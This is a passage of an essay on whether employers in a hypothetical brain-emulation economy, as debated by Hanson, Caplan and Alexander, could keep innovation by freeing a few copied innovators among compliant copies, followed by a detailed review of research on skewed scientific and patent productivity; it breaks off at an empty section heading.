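# A few independent innovators among many compliant workers: could emulation employers keep innovation this way?

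## The emulation economy and the idea of a split workforce

A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) asked what an economy would look like once emulations, which he calls "ems", were cheap. He set aside the questions that most people who discuss the idea ask, which are whether an emulation would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. He concluded that copies of a small number of people would do nearly all the work. In 2016, Hanson and two of his reviewers argued at length about which people would be copied and how much independence the copies would keep.

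To make an emulation, engineers would need a lot of cheap computing power, a brain scan detailed enough to show each cell's type and connections, and a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Hanson explained in a talk on the book that if engineers connected the cell models as in the scan, the result should respond to the world as the original brain would. It could hold a conversation. It would remember being human a moment earlier, and someone would have to convince it that it was now the emulation. Engineers could do all this without a theory of how brains produce thought, so Hanson assumes that they can run a mind and change its speed, but can make only a limited set of tweaks to its design.

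As of October 2026, the technology is still far off. Neuroscientists finished a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, in 2024. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring map doesn't include the models of cell behaviour that an emulation would also need. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book in May 2016, pointed out that attempts to simulate even a nematode worm had mostly failed. Hanson guessed that emulations would take roughly a century to arrive. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then. Alexander doubted that emulations would come first, and the assumption looks weaker now.

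### What copying does to hiring

An emulation is a file, so anyone who has the file and spare hardware can start a second copy with the same memories and mental habits. The two then develop separately. The *template* is the scanned person, or any later emulation that an employer keeps as a starting point for copies. A *clan* is all the copies descended from one scanned person. A *saved state* is a snapshot of an emulation from which an employer can start identical copies later. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store one every five minutes of their subjective time.

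Alexander imagines Google with a thousand vacancies for Ruby programmers. Today it would have to find a thousand people, but with emulations it could find one very good, very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times. Training also costs less, because the employer can put one copy through the course and then copy the graduate. Copying reduces the time spent on rest too. A hospital could let an emulated surgeon sleep for one night, store the rested surgeon, and then, whenever the working copy tires, delete it and start a fresh one. Hanson calls such short-lived copies spurs and expects them to do most of the work in the economy, many of them on tasks that last about an hour.

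Pay then falls a long way. Suppose that an hour of hardware costs one dollar and an hour of a good lawyer's work sells for a hundred. Whoever controls the lawyer's template profits by starting more copies as long as the work sells for more than the hardware costs. A single clan of lawyers could keep the price up by limiting its numbers, but a thousand rival clans would find that very hard, since any one of them gains by undercutting the rest. Hanson estimates that once a thousand scanned people are competing for jobs, and a thousand useful mental tweaks are available, almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and its utilities. He expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive clans. A review in the magazine Reason, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, puts the possible size of each clan at billions or even trillions of copies.

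In a market like that, small differences between people have enormous consequences. No firm today can hire the best programmer in the world a thousand times over, so the ten-thousandth best finds a job too. With copying, the second-best template for a job may get no posts at all. What employers compare is output per unit of cost, and the cost has two parts: the hardware, which is roughly the same for everyone, and whatever it takes to keep the worker on the task, which varies a good deal from person to person. None of the disputants wrote the comparison down as a formula, but it helps to have one. Let *y* be a template's output per hour, *h* the cost of the hardware, and *s* the cost of supervising, bargaining with and (if it comes to that) coercing the worker. Employers then rank templates by

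$$\frac{y}{h+s}$$

Compliance, or docility, means readiness to follow instructions without resistance or bargaining. It should lower *s*, the cost a template adds to that of its hardware. If a stubborn template adds a fifth to the hardware cost and a compliant one adds nothing, employers will choose the compliant one for every job in which the stubborn one is less than 20 per cent more productive. The disagreement was largely over how compliance affects productivity, *y*.

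### The argument over docility

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague in economics at George Mason University, reviewed the book unfavorably in June 2016. One of his ten objections was to Hanson's method, which is to argue by analogy that emulations, being copies of people, will behave as people typically do in the same situation. But Hanson also says that employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity. Caplan asked why they would not pick the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with hardly any private life who serve an employer without complaint. If they did, most of what Hanson infers from ordinary people would be the opposite of the truth. In a shorter statement a few days later, Caplan (2016) concluded that emulations chosen this way would differ only modestly from any other AI.

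Caplan argued in July that docile slaves save their owners money, because owners have to spend resources frightening rebellious ones into obedience. That, he said, is why slaveholders used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers". An owner of emulations can skip the breaking and choose a docile brain to emulate at the start.

Caplan also set out the longer argument behind this that July. He argued that most humans would not regard emulations as human, and the law would follow their feelings. Humans would decide which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in. With no moral or legal barrier, an owner's only selfish reason to treat a worker well would be not knowing what the worker could really do, and the owner could soon find out by running test copies. The arrangement would last, because workers bred for docility do not organise revolts. Caplan concluded that "a large majority"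 of emulations would in effect be slaves with little human personality, which leaves a minority that matters for the discussion below.

Caplan conflates compliance, a temperament, with slavery, a legal status, though a free person can be compliant and a slave defiant. His argument relies on both, since Caplan (2016) expects terror to work on anyone who cannot quit, even at complex tasks, and cites Stalin's nuclear scientists as his example. *Autonomy*, the freedom to choose one's problems or methods, is a separate condition of work that an employer can grant or withhold whatever the worker's character. Much of the misunderstanding in the 2016 exchange came from treating these three things as one.

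Hanson and Caplan share more premises than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accept, as Hanson put it in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, that a competitive economy would look for the most productive combinations of person, mental tweak, training and work habits. But Hanson concluded that the best evidence about emulations is therefore the most productive people alive now or known from history, and the ones he knew were nothing like robots. He asked Caplan to name any who were. He said he had read dozens of articles on what goes with productivity at work and had never seen a claim that robot-like workers did best in modern jobs. In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson added that docility could be the most important quality in a worker only if rebellion were frequent and expensive, and that it is a poor fit for jobs that require creativity, careful thought, initiative or persuasion.

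Today's most productive people are often not docile. This is some evidence for Hanson, and Caplan offered no studies of his own against it. But these people can resign, so an employer who wants their output has to put up with their temperament. No employer has ever been able to search all of humanity for someone equally able and more pliable. Because these people don't need to be docile, their example can't show that docility would make them less productive, which is the claim Hanson needs.

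His reading on slavery has a similar gap. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson reports finding no data on slaves and docility, and he concludes that owners put little emphasis on it. Yet he lists a guarantee that a slave would not run away among the things that raised the slave's price in the American South, and this is surely part of what Caplan has in mind. Hanson also looked up how docility fits into the standard five-factor description of personality. Psychologists group it with submissiveness and dependence under "passivity", which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, somewhat with agreeableness, and with low openness to new ideas. Of these, only agreeableness predicts higher productivity in most jobs, so an employer who chose people for docility might end up with an anxious staff. That would be a real difficulty with a few dozen applicants, but it is a minor one for an employer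 choosing a thousand templates from billions of people, because the correlation leaves plenty of people who are both docile and calm.

Hanson himself does not picture emulation workers as especially defiant. In his summary of the book, they tend to be agreeable, conscientious and smart, and they flatter their bosses more and criticise them less than people do today. In his first reply, *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson allowed that emulations might be somewhat more submissive and workaholic than present workers. He noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept far more open ranking than foragers or farmers would have tolerated. He rejects the extreme version, however. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan went through five random pages of the book and supposed emulations that never argue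 among themselves and do not even form clans, since they belong to their owners' teams. He scored the pages as 80 per cent wrong. Hanson recounted and got 12 disagreements out of 19 judgements, or 63 per cent. He had said that docility did not matter much for most of his book, but by his own count half of these disagreements came from the assumption of robot-like docility alone.

Alexander reached a conclusion similar to Caplan's, but his employers could copy anyone and alter the copy instead of having to choose a docile person. One alteration is a permanent stimulant applied only to the brain regions where it sharpens attention. Employers would not have the usual worries about its effects on the body, and they could reload a backup if the mind went wrong. The other is a switch to the worker's reward centre, controlled by the boss. Together, he thought, these would produce workers who neither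 have nor want any thought beyond the task. He saw few obstacles. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same subject, and if 99 per cent of people found the practice horrifying, employers could copy the 1 per cent who did not mind.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander had too little respect for the way human minds already work. He argued that breaks make workers more productive, and that the gain does not seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Mind-wandering takes time from the immediate task but helps workers look for hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to the task often lose out to those who also attend to work relationships and office politics. Hanson's example was Alexander himself, who wrote long, careful essays while holding a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Hanson doubted that using drugs to suppress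 Alexander's wandering thoughts would make him more productive overall.

The point about breaks is the weaker part of this reply. A worker who starts each task from a rested saved state and stops after an hour hardly needs a break, and Hanson himself forecasts that many tasks will run this way. The point about wandering minds is stronger, because an employer cannot prepare a saved state that has already noticed a problem nobody knows about. A worker who lasts only an hour may notice the problem, but the thought is lost when the worker ends unless the job includes some way to report it. Hanson cannot see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early period of emulation, which his book covers, but he does not extend that claim to later periods.

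### Freedom for a few

By late July, in *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson had come to see the two critics as both fearing that competition tends to produce docile, inhuman workers unless strong moral feeling holds it back. All three men mostly argued as if one answer had to cover most of the economy, though it need not. Checking invoices and looking for a new catalyst may call for different temperaments and different amounts of freedom, and an employer who can copy workers can fill each kind of job separately.

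A split workforce applies that thought by combining the premises of the two sides. A large majority of jobs go to copies of compliant people, as Caplan expects, or to copies that engineers have altered to stay on task, as Alexander expects. A small minority go to copies of a few exceptional innovators, who keep the independence that Hanson thinks creative work requires.

Hanson comes closest to the idea of a split workforce in *The Future of Slavery*, where he matches kinds of control to kinds of job. Under full control, the owner dictates the worker's actions and enforces them with pain. He thinks this was probably efficient for plantation work, and he names galley rowing and silver mining as other typical cases. Under mixed control, the worker decides the details of the work, is rarely punished and keeps some of the income. Owners used this more for complex jobs that required discretion,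 intelligence or creativity. Hanson grants that a few jobs in an emulation economy might suit full control, but he thinks most would be complex, so tightly controlled workers would be a minority in his version rather than the majority, as they are in the split workforce.

An employer could limit the cost of independence by granting it to only a few workers. If independence adds a fifth to the cost of a worker, granting it to everybody raises a firm's labour bill by 20 per cent, while granting it to one worker in a thousand raises the bill by 0.02 per cent. If the free workers then find a better method, the firm can teach it to one compliant template and make all further copies from that template. On Hanson's view of creativity, there might be few better methods to teach without free workers. He expects innovation to matter a great deal in an emulation economy, but less than in ours, because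 factories could make workers as fast as they make machines, and more of the growth would come from adding workers.

Employers could split the workforce in more than one way. They might use different templates for the free minority and the majority, or use the same brilliant template for both, leaving some copies unaltered and dulling the rest in the way Alexander describes. If the best innovators turned out to be as compliant as anyone else, employers could staff the whole economy with compliant people and give some of them more autonomy, without needing to copy difficult people.

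For the arrangement to keep innovation going, though, several things have to be true together:

1. Innovative output is concentrated. If a small share of people makes most of the discoveries that matter, copies of a few of them may be enough. If discovery is spread widely, freeing a few people leaves most of it undone.
2. The record repeats in copies. An employer chooses a template for what the person has already done, and that is a good guide only if the success came from something in the brain, as opposed to luck, colleagues or the state of the field at the time.
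3. The majority's own contribution is dispensable. Hanson, who holds that most innovation consists of many small improvements made in the course of ordinary work, would dispute this one.
4. The findings spread. Compliant workers have to understand what the free ones discover, take it up, and adapt it to jobs that the discoverers have never done.
5. The arrangement lasts. A firm under pressure to cut costs can always save a little by trimming the free minority, and the loss may not show for years.
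6. Someone can control the minority. The employer has deliberately kept these workers independent and has made much of the firm's progress depend on them, so they are in a good position to bargain or refuse. If the only way to hold them is the costly coercion that docile workers were supposed to make unnecessary, part of the saving disappears, and so perhaps does the creativity.

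## How unequally innovative output is distributed

A split workforce makes sense only if a few people produce most of the innovation that matters. Researchers have counted papers and patents per person for a century, and the counts are nearly always *skewed*, with a small share of the people producing a large share of the total. The sizes of these shares vary from count to count. Few of the counts cover breakthroughs, the very highest-impact inventions and findings, which are what an employer would most want from a free minority.

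### Lotka's law

The best-known count of papers per author, and one of the oldest, is Lotka's *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926). Lotka used ten years of the index to Chemical Abstracts to count the papers by each author whose surname began with A or B. When he plotted the number of authors against the number of papers on logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line, with a slope of 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for a smaller set of physicists. Lotka's law rounds the slope to 2, so the number of authors with *n* papers falls as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten.

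To turn the law into shares, suppose that nobody writes more than 100 papers. The proportion of authors with ten or more is then

$$\frac{\sum_{n=10}^{100} 1/n^2}{\sum_{n=1}^{100} 1/n^2} = \frac{0.095}{1.635} \approx 5.8\%$$

Each author with *n* papers contributes *n* of them to the total, so the papers in each group go as *n* × 1/*n*², or 1/*n*. The share of all papers that these authors wrote is

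$$\frac{\sum_{n=10}^{100} 1/n}{\sum_{n=1}^{100} 1/n} = \frac{2.358}{5.187} \approx 45\%$$

About 6 per cent of the authors write 45 per cent of the papers. The top 1 per cent, who have 39 papers or more, write about 18 per cent. The 61 per cent who have only one paper write 19 per cent.

Raising the cap above 100 increases the top authors' share of papers, because the sum of 1/*n* keeps growing. With a cap of 1,000, authors with ten or more papers are still only 6 per cent of the total, but they write 62 per cent of the papers. Lotka's most prolific chemist had 346 papers, so neither cap is obviously right.

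Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, went back to the 6,891 chemists and fitted a curve that doesn't need an arbitrary cap. It multiplies the power law by a factor that shrinks as the number of papers rises:

$$p(n) \propto n^{-1.815}\, e^{-0.0173n}$$

The second factor is close to 1 for authors with a handful of papers, but at 100 papers it cuts the expected number of authors to about 18 per cent of what the power law alone would give. The new curve fits much better by the usual statistical test, though Smolinsky warns that with thousands of data points even a small difference between two curves can look decisive. The shares calculated from his curve are 6.5 per cent of authors and 45 per cent of papers, so the simple version with a cap of 100 happens to be a good approximation for Lotka's chemists.

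| Curve | Who is in the top group | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n*², cap of 100 | Ten or more papers | 5.8% | 45% |
| 1/*n*², cap of 1,000 | Ten or more papers | 6.3% | 62% |
| Smolinsky's fit, no cap | Ten or more papers | 6.5% | 45% |
| 1/*n*³, cap of 100 | Three or more papers | 6.4% | 24% |

The last row shows a steeper law, under which prolific authors are rarer. A top group of about the same size writes only 24 per cent of the papers. Inventors may follow a law steeper than Lotka's.

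### Shockley's explanation

In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) asked why researchers in the same kind of laboratory differ so much, and found that some publish at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or how many words they can speak in a minute.

His explanation was that a paper needs several abilities at once. The author has to think of a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, have the determination to submit the paper, and persist with whatever changes the journal wants. If *p*₁ is the chance of getting past the first of these hurdles, *p*₂ the chance of getting past the second, and so on, the rate of output is proportional to the product:

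$$\text{output} \propto p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_8$$

If output is the product of eight abilities, someone who is 50 per cent better than a colleague at each will produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Moderate advantages can therefore produce large differences in output without anyone having a rare gift.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Output should therefore follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail. If, for illustration, the eight abilities vary independently and one standard deviation in any of them multiplies output by 1.5, the top 10 per cent of researchers produce about 45 per cent of the output, and the top 1 per cent about 12 per cent. About one researcher in 430 produces at least 26 times as much as the median. But only about one in 2.5 million is at least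 one standard deviation above the middle on all eight abilities, so almost everyone at that level of output is very strong in some abilities and ordinary in others.

The model also implies that one very weak ability ruins a person's record. The ecologist Brian McGill, in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*, points out that being hopeless at writing up can cancel out being excellent at finding problems. Some of his readers replied that a collaborator can cover the weak ability. This matters to an emulation employer because someone who finds superb problems but never finishes a paper might be an excellent template, given a few compliant copies to do the finishing. Such a person has almost no record, so ranking candidates by past output would miss them.

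By McGill's account, Shockley also concluded that managers should hire from the extreme upper tail even at a premium, because the best researcher in a laboratory earned perhaps 50 to 100 per cent more than the average one but produced ten times as much or more. The argument is stronger if workers can be copied. If employers rank templates by output per unit of cost, a template with ten times the output of a fully compliant rival would break even with that rival if supervising it and bargaining with it cost nine times as much as its hardware. The expense of an independent temperament therefore hardly matters next to a tenfold difference in output, provided that the copy is as productive as the original.

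### Inventors in companies

Papers are a poor measure of most commercial innovation, so several researchers have repeated Lotka's exercise with patents. Narin and Breitzman did so in 1995 for inventors of semiconductor technology at Xerox, AT&T, Fuji Electric and Matsushita Electric. *Patent Bibliometrics* (Narin, 1994) reports that over eight years at Xerox, 119 inventors had one patent, 16 had two, 10 had three, and one had 18. Given 119 inventors with one patent, Lotka's law would predict about 30 with two and 13 with three. Narin suspected that the distribution is somewhat steeper for patents than for papers. If so, the top inventors' share of patents is smaller than Lotka's 45 per cent, perhaps much smaller, though a sample of a few hundred people at most is weak evidence of the exact slope.

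Ernst, Leptien and Vitt (2000) studied the number and quality of patents by inventors in 43 German companies, and also found a skewed distribution. Mariani and Romanelli (2006), in *"Stacking" or "Picking" Patents?*, noted that this earlier work on industrial inventors had not investigated the reasons for the disparities, and tried to do so with a larger sample. They took 793 people from PatVal-EU, a survey of the inventors of 9,017 European patents. These people were from Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Britain, and worked in five fields, from optics to civil engineering. Mariani and Romanelli then collected all 4,376 European patents that listed any of them as an inventor between 1988 and 1998.

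The distribution was skewed, with an average of 5.5 patents per inventor and a median of 3. The median under Lotka's law is 1, so most of these inventors look more prolific than Lotka's chemists. The sampling probably explains part of this. The survey found inventors through their patents, so someone with ten patents was about ten times as likely to be sampled as someone with one, and occasional inventors were underrepresented. *The Lifecycle of Inventors* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2016) adds that surveys of this kind have low response rates and that the people who answer may not be typical.

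Siemens is an extreme case. Karin Hoisl, of the University of Munich, reports that the 13 winners of the company's 2004 inventor award were responsible for about 600 inventions that year, or 7.5 per cent of all those its staff reported. The winners averaged about 46 inventions each, while the company as a whole, with 50,000 employees in research and development, had about one for every six of them. But Siemens chose the winners because they had had an exceptional year, and people chosen that way usually look less exceptional the next year.

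### How counting rules move the shares

The newest and most dramatic figures come from PatentWorld's *Top Inventors*, an unsigned analysis of US patents from 1976 to September 2025. It ranks inventors by their total number of patents. The top 5 per cent accounted for 63.2 per cent of the patents granted in 2024, up from 26 per cent in the year when their share was lowest. PatentWorld takes the rise to mean that a small group of professional inventors increasingly dominates.

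Most of the rise could come from larger teams, without top inventors doing any more of the work. The site doesn't state how it counts a patent with several inventors. If it credits the patent to the top group whenever any of its inventors belongs to that group, and top inventors account for 26 per cent of all inventor listings on patents, then a patent with one inventor has a 26 per cent chance of counting for the top group. A patent with three inventors, drawn independently, has a chance of 1 − 0.74³, or about 59 per cent.

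The problem arises on a small scale too. If the head of a laboratory signs ten patents, each with a different junior colleague, dividing the credit equally gives the head half of each. Lotka credited only the senior author, so one of the pair would get full credit for each paper and the other none. Narin gave every inventor on a patent full credit, so the head would get credit for all ten. PatentWorld's record holder, Shunpei Yamazaki, has 6,709 US patents, or about 135 a year for half a century. Nobody can have done the main inventive work on a new patent every three days for that long, so giving him full credit for each must overstate what one copy of him could do alone.

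Matching patents by inventor name can make output look more or less unequal than it is. Merging the records of two people called Hans Müller makes them look like one more prolific inventor, while a prolific woman who patents under two surnames can be counted as two ordinary inventors. Mariani and Romanelli used matching software, removed other people's patents by hand, and searched the internet to settle doubtful cases. Bell and colleagues had better US data because they linked patents to tax records, which follow people through changes of name and city. They matched about 88 per cent of the inventors on recent patent applications, and their data covered over 1.2 million inventors. They report that inventors' incomes are also very skewed, though income is a loose measure of inventive output.

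The measured inequality also depends on who is counted. An author index omits people who never published. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, says of Shockley's data that more than a third of the staff in a typical large laboratory had produced no papers in four years. If such people are included, Lotka's top 6 per cent of authors become the top 4 per cent of staff, with the same 45 per cent of the papers. Over a longer period, some of them would publish. Any claim that "the top *x* per cent produce *y* per cent" therefore depends on who is counted and over what period, and an employer who used one to decide how many independent workers to keep could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

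### Stars in other kinds of work

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that the pattern extends beyond research. In 198 samples covering about 633,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, they found that a power law fitted better than a bell curve about 94 per cent of the time. If they are right about work in general, an emulation employer should expect stars in nearly every job, including those meant for the compliant majority.

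However, a lognormal distribution, or a power law with a cutoff like Smolinsky's, would also have passed this test, because both look more like a power law than a bell curve. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley (2017) compared more kinds of curve and found that distributions with a thinner, exponential tail described most samples best. These distributions still include star performers, but fewer extreme ones than a pure power law predicts.

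Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) raised a more basic objection, to the measures themselves. Counts of articles in top journals, or of major awards, record only rare successes among people who have already passed a severe selection, so they can look extremely skewed even if the underlying performance is not. They argued that performance is much closer to a bell curve when everyone has a similar opportunity to perform and the measure covers the whole range of behaviour on the job. This seems right for invoice checking but much less so for research, where the employer is paying mostly for the rare successes.

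In a later paper, Aguinis (2015) and his co-authors found that jobs with more autonomy had a larger proportion of stars, while jobs with a low ceiling on output had a smaller proportion. Autonomy may allow differences between people to show, or employers may give more autonomy in the kinds of work where people differ most. We can't tell which from a correlation. If autonomy does allow differences to show, an employer who directs all its workers closely would have trouble finding out which of them belong in the independent minority.

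### From many patents to a breakthrough

The value of single inventions is also skewed, probably more so than the amount people produce. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight sets of data on the returns from inventions and innovations, and found that the most valuable 10 per cent brought in between 48 and 93 per cent of the total. Data on monetary returns are rare, so most researchers count how often later patents cite a patent. This measure is rough, but some evidence supports it. Narin describes a study in which senior staff at Kodak rated the company's patents in silver halide photography, and those with at least five or ten citations ranked well above the rest.

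We can't infer from the skew in value who makes the valuable inventions. The most prolific inventors might also make the most valuable inventions, or they might produce mostly trivial ones while the breakthroughs come from people who patent once.

Lee Fleming, who studies invention, wrote *Breakthroughs and the 'Long Tail' of Innovation* for MIT Sloan Management Review. He argued that almost all inventions are useless, a few have moderate value, and a very few are breakthroughs. He proposed that managers separately measure the number of attempts ("shots on goal"), their average value, and the value of the best. A change that improves one measure may harm another. More diverse teams, for example, make more attempts and have a lower average, but their results vary more, so they produce more failures and more breakthroughs. A manager who judged teams by their average would break up the diverse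 ones despite their additional breakthroughs.

Mariani and Romanelli measured the number of patents, their average quality and the quality of the best one for 793 inventors. People with doctorates, people in large firms and people on large projects had more patents. Of these factors, only project size affected average quality, and only slightly, once the researchers used an index that combined citations received, citations made and the number of claims. Inventors with more patents had about the same average quality as others but a better best patent, as one would expect if the quality of each patent were a random draw from the same distribution. These estimates assume that the researchers controlled for everything that affects both number and quality, which they admit is a hypothesis.

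PatentWorld's figures suggest that prolific inventors' patents are somewhat better on average. For 2015, patents by the top 12 per cent of inventors received an average of 9.8 later citations, against 5.7 for everybody else's. Some of this gap probably comes from large companies citing their own patents. In 2024, 15 per cent of the citations in top inventors' patents were to earlier patents with the same owner, against 5.5 per cent for other inventors. Mariani and Romanelli had the same problem, since large firms' advantage in citations disappeared when the two researchers switched to their own index.

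Suppose 10,000 inventors follow Lotka's law with a cap of 100 patents each, the best patent in every thousand counts as a breakthrough, and every patent has the same chance of being one. The inventors have about 31,700 patents between them, and so about 32 breakthroughs. At most 32 people, or 0.3 per cent of the inventors, hold all the breakthroughs. Breakthroughs are therefore far more concentrated than patents, but in this example talent plays no part in that, because the concentration arises from there being fewer breakthroughs than inventors.

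In the same example, the inventors with ten or more patents would make about 14 of the 32 breakthroughs, and the other 94 per cent of inventors would make about 18. This weakens the case for freeing only a few inventors. Even if a prolific inventor's patent were twice as likely as anyone else's to be a breakthrough, the other inventors would still account for more than a third of breakthroughs. An employer could start more copies of the prolific inventors to make up the number of breakthroughs. It is much less clear whether those copies would find what the others would have found, since a thousand copies of one mind are much less varied than a thousand people.

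### The same curve from different causes

Shockley explained the skewed distribution by differences in ability, but it can also arise among equally able scientists if each success makes the next one more likely. A scientist with a good paper gets a better post, more money and more students, and so writes more papers. Price showed in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* that a process of this kind can lead to an inverse square law, which is Lotka's law, as a limiting case.

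Chance can help widen the gap between the most prolific researchers and the rest. Smolinsky suspects that Lotka's curve comes from a compound process, in which people publish at random around their own rates and have careers of different lengths. A researcher who stays for forty years will publish more than one who leaves after five, even if both work at the same speed. Ability, luck and cumulative advantage could all affect output in the same laboratory, and testing how well a curve fits the totals can't show how much each contributes.

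The curve also covers only people who became inventors. Bell and colleagues found that American children with parents in the top 1 per cent of incomes were more than ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Among pupils in New York City, mathematics scores at about age eight accounted for only around 30 per cent of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor. Growing up near inventors in a particular field made a child more likely to invent in that field. If an employer could choose from all of humanity, many of the people it wanted would therefore be far down the distribution or missing from it, because they never had the chance to build a record.

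## Whether a top innovator's record would repeat in a copy

A copy of a top innovator would lack the original's laboratory, rank and colleagues, and might not be as lucky. How well it did would depend on what caused the original's success. There are five main explanations, and several can be true of the same career. The person may have a lasting ability to do better work than others, or may make more attempts. They may have been lucky, or have gained from cumulative advantage, where each success makes the next one easier. Or the employer may have provided equipment and colleagues with which many people would have done well.

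A copy keeps whatever these causes left in the original's brain, but not the circumstances the original worked in. If a chemist's first job was, by luck, with a superb experimenter, every copy of her will have what she learned there. If the same job later got her a bigger laboratory, the copies gain nothing from that unless the employer builds them one. An employer can replace money and equipment, and perhaps even colleagues if it copies them too, but it can't return the field to its earlier state. If someone solved a great problem just as it became soluble, their copies will start work after it has been solved.

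### How far a copy falls back

Suppose the logarithm of output follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, as Shockley's account of research output roughly implies. Suppose also that a share ρ of the variance comes from lasting differences between people, and the rest from luck and circumstances, which each copy draws afresh. The template's log output was *z* standard deviations above the mean.

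The best guess for the personal part of the template's lead is ρ*z*σ. That guess may be wrong, which adds a variance of ρ(1 − ρ)σ², and the copy will have luck of its own, with a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Together they come to (1 − ρ²)σ². To get expected output from a bell curve in logarithms, add half the variance to the mean and take the exponential. Dividing the result by the same quantity for the whole population gives

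$$\frac{\text{expected output of a fresh copy}}{\text{population mean}} = e^{\rho z\sigma-\rho^2\sigma^2/2}$$

If σ = 1 and *z* = 3, the template did better than all but about one person in 740, and its record is 12 times the population mean. For these values, the table gives the expected output of a copy and the most an employer could afford to spend on supervising it if the alternative were an average worker who cost nothing beyond the hardware. The last column is instead for a one-in-a-billion record, *z* = 6.

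| Share of variance that belongs to the person (ρ) | Copy's output, *z* = 3 | Affordable supervision, as a multiple of hardware cost | Copy's output, *z* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 times the mean | 11 | 245 times the mean |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 3 | 18 times |
| 0.2 | 1.8 times | 0.8 | 3.3 times |

Searching a very large population partly makes up for the loss, but nobody knows whether the bell curve holds as far out as one person in a billion.

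But the employer can also look for compliant people with strong records, so comparing a stubborn innovator with an average worker overstates the benefit of copying the innovator. Suppose that a stubborn candidate scored *z* = 3 and a compliant one *z* = 2.5. Their copies' outputs differ by a factor of exp(0.5ρσ), which is 1.65 when ρ is 1, 1.28 when it is 0.5 and 1.11 when it is 0.2. If the stubborn candidate's temperament adds 20 per cent to the hardware cost, copying that candidate is worthwhile in the first two cases but not in the third. The case for copying difficult people therefore depends heavily on ρ, which depends on what the employer measures and for how long.

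### Talent times luck

*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate scientists' ability from luck. The study covered 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years and counted each paper's citations in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn, a chemist, did his prizewinning work after Yale had forced him to retire. Most of the physicists published their most cited paper in their first 20 years, but shuffling the citation counts among each person's papers produced the same timing, so changes in how many papers people wrote were enough to explain it.

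Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which everyone draws papers from the same lottery and the only difference between scientists is how many tickets they hold. It failed in two ways. The best papers of prolific physicists were better than extra tickets alone would produce, and physicists with one very highly cited paper tended to have well-cited other papers too. They therefore gave each scientist *i* a fixed personal factor, *Q*, which multiplies the random potential *p* of every project:

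$$\text{impact} = Q_i \times p$$

The draws of *p* come from one distribution for everybody. A great paper needs both a high *Q* and a lucky draw.

In the fitted model the variance of log *Q* is 0.21 and the variance of log *p* is 0.93. For a single paper, the person therefore accounts for 0.21/1.14, or about 18 per cent, of the variance. An employer who picks a template for one brilliant paper is close to the bottom row of the table. Luck averages out over a longer record, and for the average log impact of *n* papers the person's share is

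$$\rho_n = \frac{0.21}{0.21 + 0.93/n}$$

With 20 papers that comes to 82 per cent. So the employer should look at someone's whole body of work and give little weight to their single biggest success. Sinatra and colleagues found something similar when they compared several ways of ranking the physicists to see which best picked out the Nobel laureates. Ranking by *Q* did better than ranking by total citations or by most cited paper, and ranking by number of papers did worst.

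*Q* also seems to be stable. The researchers estimated it separately for the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. In 95 per cent of cases, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would produce. They put the error in *Q* below 10 per cent after 20 papers, but their variances imply about 22 per cent, so they may be measuring the error differently.

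Copying makes a high *Q* more valuable, because an employer can get more attempts by starting more copies but can't raise *Q* that way. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 and 100 papers can expect the best of them to collect about 250 citations. The typical physicist in the sample has a *Q* of about 2.5. On the fitted curves, roughly one in 120 of the first physicist's papers would reach 250 citations, against one in 14,000 of the typical physicist's, so copies of the typical physicist would have to write about 120 times as many papers to produce the same number at that level. This is the strongest quantitative argument for being choosy about templates, but the estimates come from far out in the tail, where a small error in the curve matters a great deal.

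The psychologist Dean Simonton had earlier proposed the equal-odds rule: the number of successful works a person produces rises, on average, in proportion to their total number of works. Within a career, the rule agrees with the physicists' data: periods with more papers contain more of the best ones, and no age has better odds per paper. An employer who used the rule to compare people would choose whoever makes the most attempts per hour. Sinatra and colleagues estimate a correlation of about 0.34 between log *Q* and the log of the number of papers, so prolific physicists have slightly better odds per paper than others, but many physicists with a high *Q* are not especially prolific. Simonton's rule allows for such people because it describes averages, but an employer who relied on it alone would miss them.

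### What *Q* might be

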